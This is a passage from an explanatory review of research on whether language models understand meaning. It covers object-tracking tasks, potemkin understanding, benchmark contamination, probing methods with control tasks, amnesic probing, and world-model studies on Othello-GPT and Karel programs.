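A Pythia model with only 410 million weights matched people on the second version. Two models with about 70 billion weights, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were close to perfect at every level. Earlier studies had tested roughly the same ability with a less natural task, in which models had to report the contents of numbered boxes after a series of moves. Models with up to 175 billion weights failed that task if they had been trained only on ordinary text.

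A model could take a shortcut by guessing that keys are in boxes because the two words often occur together. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the ordinary objects with nonsense words such as "kel" and with unlikely things such as a volcano or happiness. The models' accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points.

The comparison with people is less even. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which raised the human average. But people saw the question only after reading the story and probably had to answer from memory, while self-attention lets a model use every word of the story as it answers. Memory may therefore explain part of the models' lead.

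The nonsense words also don't prevent one shortcut. In every example printed in the paper for the written task, the answer is the last container named in the last sentence that mentions the object, and a system could apply this rule without keeping any record of where things are. Drożdż and Heilbron accept that outputs can't reveal which algorithm a model uses, and other researchers have started to look for the algorithm by changing hidden states.

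### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

OpenAI's GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It also correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme when asked. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this pattern after the fake villages that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great.

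"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will show it both in the definition they give and in the poems they write, so a few good questions are enough to catch the mistake. Formally, let f* be the correct way of sorting statements and examples into right and wrong uses of a concept, and let F be the set of all the ways people sort them. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any member of F that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on the keystone but not everywhere. This can happen only if the model misunderstands the concept in a way that people don't.

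Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When classifying examples, they had an error score of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, so about 28% of their yes-or-no answers were wrong.

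A second experiment tested whether a model's answers were consistent with each other. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed the same model its answer in a separate query and asked which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when models had to grade answers to questions they had written, so more reasoning didn't help on every task.

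The study's main weakness is that it didn't give the tasks to people. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. The post still expresses doubt that people would make as many mistakes as the models did, which seems right for rhyme, though perhaps not for game theory. If the pattern is real, it is mainly evidence against the claim that models represent meaning the way people do. A model that applies a concept correctly 60% of the time has some usable information about it, but that information seems to be organised differently than it is in a person.

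Newer models still show related patterns, though on different tasks. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models on puzzles from ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Three of the models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 84% and 89% of 400 puzzles. The researchers then asked the models to use the same rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Depending on the model, they succeeded at all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

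Some of that drop occurs because five tasks give a model five chances to fail. Beger and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong. The wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. The low figure is not very surprising, since an answer that breaks the true rule will usually contradict a program that implements it. The more important finding is that a model can write the correct rule in one conversation and violate it in another.

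However, each task took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again, whereas a person would remember it. Chance also affected the results. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs. The models mostly ran at low reasoning settings, and there was no formal comparison with people.

Other 2026 studies found that some models are better at judging answers than producing them, while others are better at producing them. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning turned off, were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing the acceptable answers. The strongest models nearly closed this gap on some of the simplest problems, but it remained large on code. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports the opposite for reasoning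 models, which can solve open problems in research mathematics but don't reliably spot bad reasoning about grade-school problems. None of these studies retests the original 32 concepts, so it is unclear how often current models would define "slant rhyme" correctly and then misuse it.

### Agreement about figurative language

Overall agreement with people can also hide differences in detail. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how 211 students and several models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. The sentences included idioms, jokes and slang such as "This food is gas", which is praise. GPT-4's ratings were closest to the students', with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 between their averages.

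The researchers also used representational similarity analysis, which here means checking whether people and models gave similar ratings to the same pairs of sentences. Agreement was generally lower on this measure, particularly for idioms and slang. Some of the drop may be statistical, because the first comparison averages over all the sentences of a type, which reduces noise, while the second compares individual sentences. Both comparisons use only the ratings, so neither shows how the models' hidden states are organised.

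### Familiar questions and unequal conditions

The Codeforces problems in GPT-4's training data are an example of contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. Most benchmarks are public, so this happens easily. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, so that they referred to their subject indirectly. The accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Indirect wording could make a question harder for people as well, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. But law and ethics were the subjects where the researchers had found the most contamination.

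Even on new questions, models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple code. It got 51% right when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same. Reasoning models do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects them. Predictability also affects people, who overlook typos in predictable sentences, but an effect this large would be strange in someone who had mastered the code.

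Failures can mislead too. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone uses that ability on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question is confusing. Similarly, the base versions of the models in the story experiment had no instruction training. These models scored well when the researchers compared probabilities but did no better than chance when the models had to write the answer, so testing only written answers would have missed the ability.

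People and models also rarely take a test under the same conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people may get instructions and practice rounds while models get only the question. The conditions can also favour the models, for example when people have a time limit or have to rely on memory. A gap in scores is hard to interpret until researchers have tried to match the conditions.

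### The lookup-table argument

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass any conversation test of a fixed length without being intelligent. Only a finite number of typed conversations fit into an hour-long test, for example, so in principle programmers could write down all the sensible ones. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with the exchange so far and types the next line. Any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

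Nobody could build such a table because there are too many possible conversations, just as there were too many ten-word sequences for counting models to store. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model must therefore use something far more compact than a list of conversations.

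New test items show this more directly. The program that generates the stories about moved objects chooses from six names, twelve objects and four containers. Stories at the fourth level use three objects and three containers, which allows 6 × (12 × 11 × 10) × (4 × 3 × 2) = 190,080 combinations, not counting the nonsense words. A model that gets nearly all of a random sample right can't be recalling those stories from its training data.

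This is a good reply to anyone who thinks actual models work like Block's machine, but it doesn't answer Block's more general point. Many possible processes lie between a complete list and human understanding. BERT's word-overlap rule, for example, was compact and worked on sentences BERT had never seen, but it had little to do with what the sentences meant.

Behaviour can therefore refute a claim of competence more easily than it can identify the representation behind a correct answer. For example, a model might locate an object by choosing the last container in the last sentence that mentions it. A researcher could test for this rule with a short story: "Lila puts a key into a box. She puts a ring into a drawer. She swaps the contents of the box and the drawer." The rule gives "box", but the key is now in the drawer. If a model kept answering "box" in stories like this, however the researcher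 put the question, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't tracking the key. If it answered "drawer", that would rule out only this one rule, because the model could give the same answer by keeping track of every object or by using another rule for the word "swap".

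## Probing: reading information about meaning from hidden states

Correct answers alone can't show whether a model is tracking Lila's key, so researchers also look at its hidden states. Since nobody can interpret these states by eye, researchers train probes to read chosen properties from them.

### Building a probe

Suppose the property is the sense of "bank". A researcher collects sentences that contain the word, labels each one "river" or "money", runs them through a language model and saves the hidden state for "bank" at every layer. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a separate probe for each layer on most of that layer's hidden states and tests it on the rest. If the property belongs to words rather than sentences, such as how concrete a word is, the test should use words that were not in the training data.

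The simplest probe is linear:

softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W has one row of weights for each label, and b adds a fixed amount to each label's score. In the two-number example from the first section, "bank" had the hidden state (2.5, 1.5) after "river" and (1.5, 2.5) after "savings". Training might produce the row (1, −1) for the river sense, the row (−1, 1) for the money sense, and b = 0. After "river", "bank" then scores 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 for the river sense and −1 for the money sense, and softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 0.88 for the river sense.

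A nonlinear probe adds a layer of its own:

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a probe can read properties that no linear probe can, such as one that holds only when two coordinates have the same sign. But a flexible probe may also do the work that the researcher wants to credit to the model. For example, the hidden state for "dog" usually contains enough information to identify the word. A probe trained on grammatical labels could memorise that "dog" is a noun, as if filling in a dictionary, and get a high score even if nothing in the model separated nouns from verbs.

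### Telling the probe's knowledge from the model's

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and isn't a transformer, for part of speech, using 45 labels such as singular noun and plural noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label.

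Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe reached 97.3% accuracy on the real labels, only 0.1 points more than the linear probe, but it was far better at learning meaningless labels. Its accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

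Selectivity can also change which layer seems to hold the information. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang think this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

Low selectivity means that researchers can't tell what the probe relied on, not that the property is missing, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that extracts the property from a model with a prompt instead of a separate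 classifier. The method scored 74% on random labels, which would make it a very unselective probe, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

A good control tests for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26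 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured effort as well as accuracy. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ), the message needs about

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

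bits. A label to which the probe gave a probability of ½ costs one bit, and one to which it gave 0.99 costs about 0.014. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the full cost has to include it. In one version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels in a plain code, both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the hidden states have a simple relation to the labels, the probe predicts well after a few batches and the total message is short.

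On ELMo's first layer, a large nonlinear probe got 97.5% of the real labels and 91.9% of the random ones right. The messages differed much more in length, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. The plain code, which uses no probe, would have needed about 5,100 kilobits. The probe could learn the random labels, but only with much more data.

### Where information about word meaning appears

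Part of speech is more about grammar than meaning. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten transformers, from BERT to Qwen3-32B, for 58 properties of English words, such as how pleasant a word is, how concrete it is, or how strongly people experience the thing it names through smell. Most of the properties came from human ratings or reaction times. For each property and layer, they trained linear probes on random sets of 4,000 words and tested them on held-out words. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

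The researchers got the hidden states in three ways: by giving the model a word on its own, by putting it into the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging the word's hidden states over 50 sentences from the web. Context improved the results for every property, with a median gain of 0.112 in selectivity. It also changed where the information appeared to be. Scores for words on their own peaked more sharply and in later layers, while scores for words in context stayed at 80% to 90% of their peak across much of the network. The final layer was never the best. Many people compare meanings using final-layer vectors, so they may be missing information that is easier to read from the middle of the model.

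Despite these differences, the order of the properties was largely the same across models. Information about word frequency peaked early, followed by information about pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning. Schüle reported a similar pattern for abstract concepts in BERT.

The control in this study was weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled each property's values among the words, trained a probe on the result, and subtracted its R² from the real one to get selectivity. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the same words occurred in training and testing, so a probe could score well by memorising them. Here the test words were new, so memorising didn't help, and the shuffled R² was always negative. For example, a probe with a real R² of 0.50 and a shuffled one of −0.10 gets a selectivity of 0.60. The subtraction can also change which layer scores highest. In the five encoder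 models, which read the words on both sides of a position, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the peaks by selectivity but 30% by plain R².

Shuffling doesn't separate correlated properties either. People tend to learn common words early, so a probe for the age at which people learn a word may mostly be picking up how common the word is.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked at relations between words instead of properties of single words. They took 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (a more general word, as "animal" is to "dog") and hyponyms (a more specific one, as "beagle" is to "dog") from the WordNet dictionary, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. The pairs appeared in neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected". No word occurred in both the training and the test pairs, which prevented simple memorisation. A linear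 probe had to choose among the five classes, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are its accuracies at the best layer:

| | Pythia, 70 million weights | GPT-2, 124 million | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponyms | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernyms | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Unrelated | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Because antonyms occur in similar contexts, their vectors should be hard to tell from those of synonyms. In the middle layers, synonym, antonym and random pairs all had almost the same cosine similarity. The probe could still separate them, so the overall similarity of two vectors is a poor guide to the information they contain.

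The probes were less good at telling which word in a pair was more general. In a version of the test with only hypernyms, hyponyms and unrelated pairs, Llama's accuracy on hyponyms fell from 89% to 65% when Diera and Scherp reversed the word order and swapped the correct labels to match. Perhaps the probe partly relied on how specific the words were. "Beagle" is a specific word whether it comes first or second, so its presence would suggest the same label in either order.

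Diera and Scherp also used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each relation, they deleted the 256 features (out of 32,768) that mattered most to the probe. In Llama, this turned the probe's answer from correct to wrong for 62% of antonym pairs and 24% of synonym pairs, while deleting random features had less than a tenth of the effect. This locates the information the probe uses, but they didn't measure the effect on the words Llama predicted, so the experiment doesn't test whether Llama uses that information.

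### Colours, places and dates

Some probing results concern things outside language, such as colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev et al., 2021) compared colour words in BERT and two similar models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look to people. Fifty-one English speakers had named 330 colour chips. A linear probe predicted the chips' positions in CIELAB from the models' vectors for those names, with selectivities of up to 0.78.

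Simple counts of which words occur near the colour terms also scored well, between 0.70 and 0.72. The design may explain these high scores. The vector for each chip was an average of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people had used each name. A chip that half the people called "blue" and half called "green" got a vector halfway between the two words. The models have never seen a colour, but these weights came from people who could see the chip. Even if the 18 colour terms in the analysis had random vectors, a linear probe could recover the weights from the average and use them to estimate the colour.

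The study's second test avoided this problem because it used only the terms. It applied representational similarity analysis to check whether terms with similar vectors also named similar colours. The correlations were modest, at most 0.33, but several were statistically significant. FastText, a program that makes static embeddings, reached 0.23. So text contains some of the structure of human colour perception, and much of it is available without a transformer.

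Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the model, saved the hidden state for the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe to the latitudes and longitudes:

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A is a hidden state, the matching row of Y holds the true coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and λ keeps the probe's weights small so that the probe doesn't fit noise. For the model with 70 billion weights, R² on held-out places was 0.91. A probe for year of death, using 37,539 historical figures, reached 0.84. Nonlinear probes did barely any better (0.93 and 0.84), which suggests that the model encodes both properties roughly as directions. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

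Gurnee and Tegmark saw that the map could come from the probe. If the model encoded only which country each place belongs to, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from the training labels and put every place at the centre of its country. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place in a missing country, they measured the share of all places whose predicted position was closer to the right spot than its own. Leaving countries out raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They considered this only weak evidence against the possibility that the model encodes just countries, because it could also encode larger regions.

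Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with static embeddings. GloVe, which learns its vectors from how often words occur together, reached an R² of about 0.5 for both coordinates and year of death, compared with 0.88 and 0.78 for the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2. Some of the clues in the word vectors are easy to recognise. For example, places further east tend to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising".

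A single place name can refer to several places, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These got an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama-2 got about 0.9 and 0.82 on the same items. A high R² is also less informative here than it looks, because always guessing the average position of each place's country would get about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only 0.35 with true latitude, and within centuries, its predicted years of death were nearly unrelated to the real ones.

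When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position. This is a harder test than leaving out a single country, because it usually removes the country's neighbours from the training data too.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama-2, which had to work out which place a name referred to, whereas the article vectors came with that information. Llama-2's typical error was still much smaller, at 758 km against 2,448 km. The largest Llama-2 may do better still, but Barenholtz didn't test it. The static vectors show that text contains information about location and that even a simple program can pick it up. This weakens the inference from an accurate probe to an internal map, but it isn't evidence against the information being present in the hidden states.

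The same applies to claims about emotions. Other researchers reported that hidden states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reveal which emotion a character in a story feels, even when the story never names it. Barenholtz averaged static word vectors for stories written under the same instructions, and this alone identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of cases. Averaging can work because a story about grief uses words that occur near "grief" in other texts.

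In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the order of dates and places without training a probe. They used a few examples to define an axis through a model's output vectors, then ranked texts by their position along it. The method can memorise little from so few examples, but it can still pick up the word associations that Barenholtz describes.

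### Presence without use or likeness

A well-controlled probe supports presence, but by itself it supports neither use nor likeness.

A successful probe doesn't show that a model represents meaning the way people do, because the probe uses any direction that works and ignores the rest of the hidden state. Suppose one number out of 768 identified the speaker of a recording perfectly and the other 767 described the sounds. A probe for the speaker would be perfectly accurate, even though the speaker accounted for very little of the hidden state. Two systems could both pass such a probe and still organise nearly everything else differently.

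Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found something close to this in wav2vec2, a transformer trained on speech. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy but the speech sound with only 70.3%. They then used what they call an encoding probe, which works in reverse and predicts the hidden state from known features. They removed one group of features at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became, to estimate how much each group contributed to the state. Speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity, even though the ordinary probe identified them less accurately.

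The method also helps with correlated features. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe for nouns may just recognise the word. Shen and colleagues predicted BERT's hidden states from static word vectors together with grammatical features. Removing the word vectors made the predictions worse than removing the grammatical features did, but both removals reduced accuracy. BERT's states therefore contain grammatical information beyond what the static vectors provide. The measured contribution of each group of features depends partly on how richly the researchers describe it, so the rankings are approximate.

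To test use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's hidden states and checked whether its predictions got worse. If a probe relies on a direction u of length 1, this formula deletes it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

In the "bank" example, u is (1, −1)/√2. The formula turns both (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) into (2, 2), so no probe could tell the two senses apart. A real property can involve many directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new linear probe after each deletion and removed its directions as well, until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label.

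BERT normally guessed a hidden word correctly 57% of the time. Deleting information about 12 broad parts of speech from its last layer lowered this to 33%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 55%. A probe could also tell with 86% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% from always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting the information about phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one point. BERT may still have used that information in earlier layers.

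The original method also removed a lot of unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). For two of three grammatical properties, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the chosen ones. They then tried a method that removes only one direction per category. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, deleting the 12 broad parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 94% to 87%, while deleting 12 random directions had almost no effect. Elazar and colleagues had reported a fall to 62%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much less than the first result implied.

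In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) test for distinctions in meaning without training a classifier. They briefly train a language model on one odd example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", and see where else the change spreads. If the model treats the bird and food senses of "duck" differently, "glam" should replace "duck" more readily in other sentences about birds than in sentences about food. In a test with the ending "-er", changes to words like "teacher" spread mainly to similar nouns, and changes to words like "taller" spread mainly to other comparatives. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, RoBERTa-large scored 0.89 after its normal training and 0.52 with random weights. Cosine similarity separated the two groups about as well at its best layer, but it can't show that the model's own learning follows the distinction.

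## Models trained on small worlds where the truth is known

Nobody can completely describe the world that ordinary text comes from, so it is hard to say what a correct internal representation of it would look like. Some researchers therefore train transformers from scratch on sequences from a small world whose rules they know exactly, such as a board game. They then check whether the model has developed a world model, an internal representation of that world's state and rules. Because they know the true state at every step, they can also put a false state into the model and work out what it should then predict.

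### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs some distance away.

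In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It had one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The embeddings began as random numbers, so the model started with no information that C4 is next to B4, that there are two colours or that there is a board.

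After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a model without games that open on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02% on games it hadn't seen, so memorisation can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On an untrained network it got about 26% wrong, which suggests that the probe wasn't simply working out the board by itself.

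*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong property, whether a disc is black or white. Othello-GPT predicts a move for whichever player is next, so the relevant property is whether a disc belongs to that player or to the opponent. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for the next player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and another is +1 when Black is next and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when the two coordinates have the same sign, and no linear probe can detect whether the signs match.

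When Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. The same kind of probe scored about 34% on an untrained network. That is a weak baseline, because always choosing the most common colour for each square at that point in the game gets about 62%.

The researchers could also trace how the model computes which squares are empty. A square stops being empty once its token appears in the list of moves, so attention only has to pass that information along. A probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% just after it.

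### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its hidden states until the nonlinear probe reported a different colour for one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. The edit lowered the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

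With the linear probe, a single addition is enough:

h′ = h + αu

Here u is the probe's direction for a state of one square, such as "mine", and α sets the size of the change. When Nanda and colleagues made this change at every layer, the average number of errors relative to the edited board fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction lowered the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

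Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and the edits reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised continuations for such boards. After an edit, the model's board does not match the game in the list of moves, but the model predicts the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Othello-GPT's board therefore also meets the condition that a representation must be able to be wrong, which makes it a representation in the full sense.

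A person would organise the board somewhat differently, usually describing the discs as black and white and updating the board after each move. The model's eight layers can't carry out up to 60 updates one after another, so it has to combine information from many moves in parallel. Sudoku gives another example. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on the steps of Sudoku solutions represents the groups of cells that the rules constrain together, not each cell separately, and that it uses these representations.

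### More than one way to find a legal move

The full board doesn't explain all of Othello-GPT's predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the model first had every square right with the layer where it first had all the legal moves right. From about move 30, the legal moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the model's internal board still worked late in the game, lowering the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to use several methods side by side.

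Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for these methods in the model's individual units. They tried to predict each unit's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 units well (an R² above 0.7). Some units were active when a move had become legal along a particular diagonal.

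Singh and colleagues then switched off the units that matched one such pattern. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the legal move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. The units do roughly what the trees describe, but the model often still predicted the legal move without them. Finding units that a critic could call a collection of shortcuts doesn't show that the model lacks the rules, because the rules of Othello can themselves be written as a list of patterns, one for each direction and distance.

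Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven other models, some with 7 billion weights. After training on all the random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on language often increased errors, especially when there were few training games. With 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 49% of the time if it started from random weights and 74% if it had already learned English.

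Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could make one model's hidden states resemble another's, with cosine similarities from 0.69 to 0.97. They see this as stronger evidence than earlier probes that the models represent the board in the same way. But the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so the similarity is very unlikely to come from a correct representation of the board that all the models share.

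### Programs without their intermediate steps

Karel is a simple language for teaching programming, in which commands steer a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used five of its commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the grids the program turned them into. It never showed the grids in between.

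After training, the model received five new pairs of grids and had to write a program that fitted them. It succeeded 92.4% of the time. Jin and Rinard then probed its hidden states after each command for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe with one extra layer scored 79.1%, averaged over the three properties. In the second half of training, the probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

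The probe might be computing the positions itself, though. If the hidden states contained only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, a flexible probe could learn to run the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard give the commands new meanings and train a new probe to read the resulting positions from the same hidden states. If those states contained only the grids and commands, the new probe should do as well as the original, because the same list can be run under either set of meanings.

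For example, suppose the robot faces north and the program is "move, turn right, move". It ends up one square north and one square east of where it started, facing east. In the mild version of the control, left and right trade places, so it ends up one square north and one square west, facing west. As long as no obstacles are in the way, this path is a mirror image of the original, and a probe could work out the new position from the true one fairly easily. In the adversarial version, all five commands change. "Move" now means "turn left" and "turn right" means "move", so the same program turns the robot west, moves it one square and turns it south. The true position is of little use to a probe for predicting this result.

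| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the hidden states contain only a list of commands. But the strongest probe lost only 6.2 points in the adversarial version. It could recover most of the answers under meanings the model had never encountered, so its 82.3% on the original meanings is weak evidence by itself of what the model represents. If the gap came from the model's grasp of the commands, it should have grown as the model got better at writing programs. It clearly did for the probe with one extra layer, but the relation wasn't statistically significant for the strongest probe.

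The adversarial version may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the model. Originally, two of the five commands turn the robot, one moves it and two only handle markers. With the new meanings, four commands turn it, so even a probe working from a perfect list of commands would have more turns to track. Swapping left and right is a fairer test because the number of turns and moves stays the same, and there the scores fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points. This is reasonable evidence that the hidden states contain something about what the programs do, but not that they contain a full simulation.

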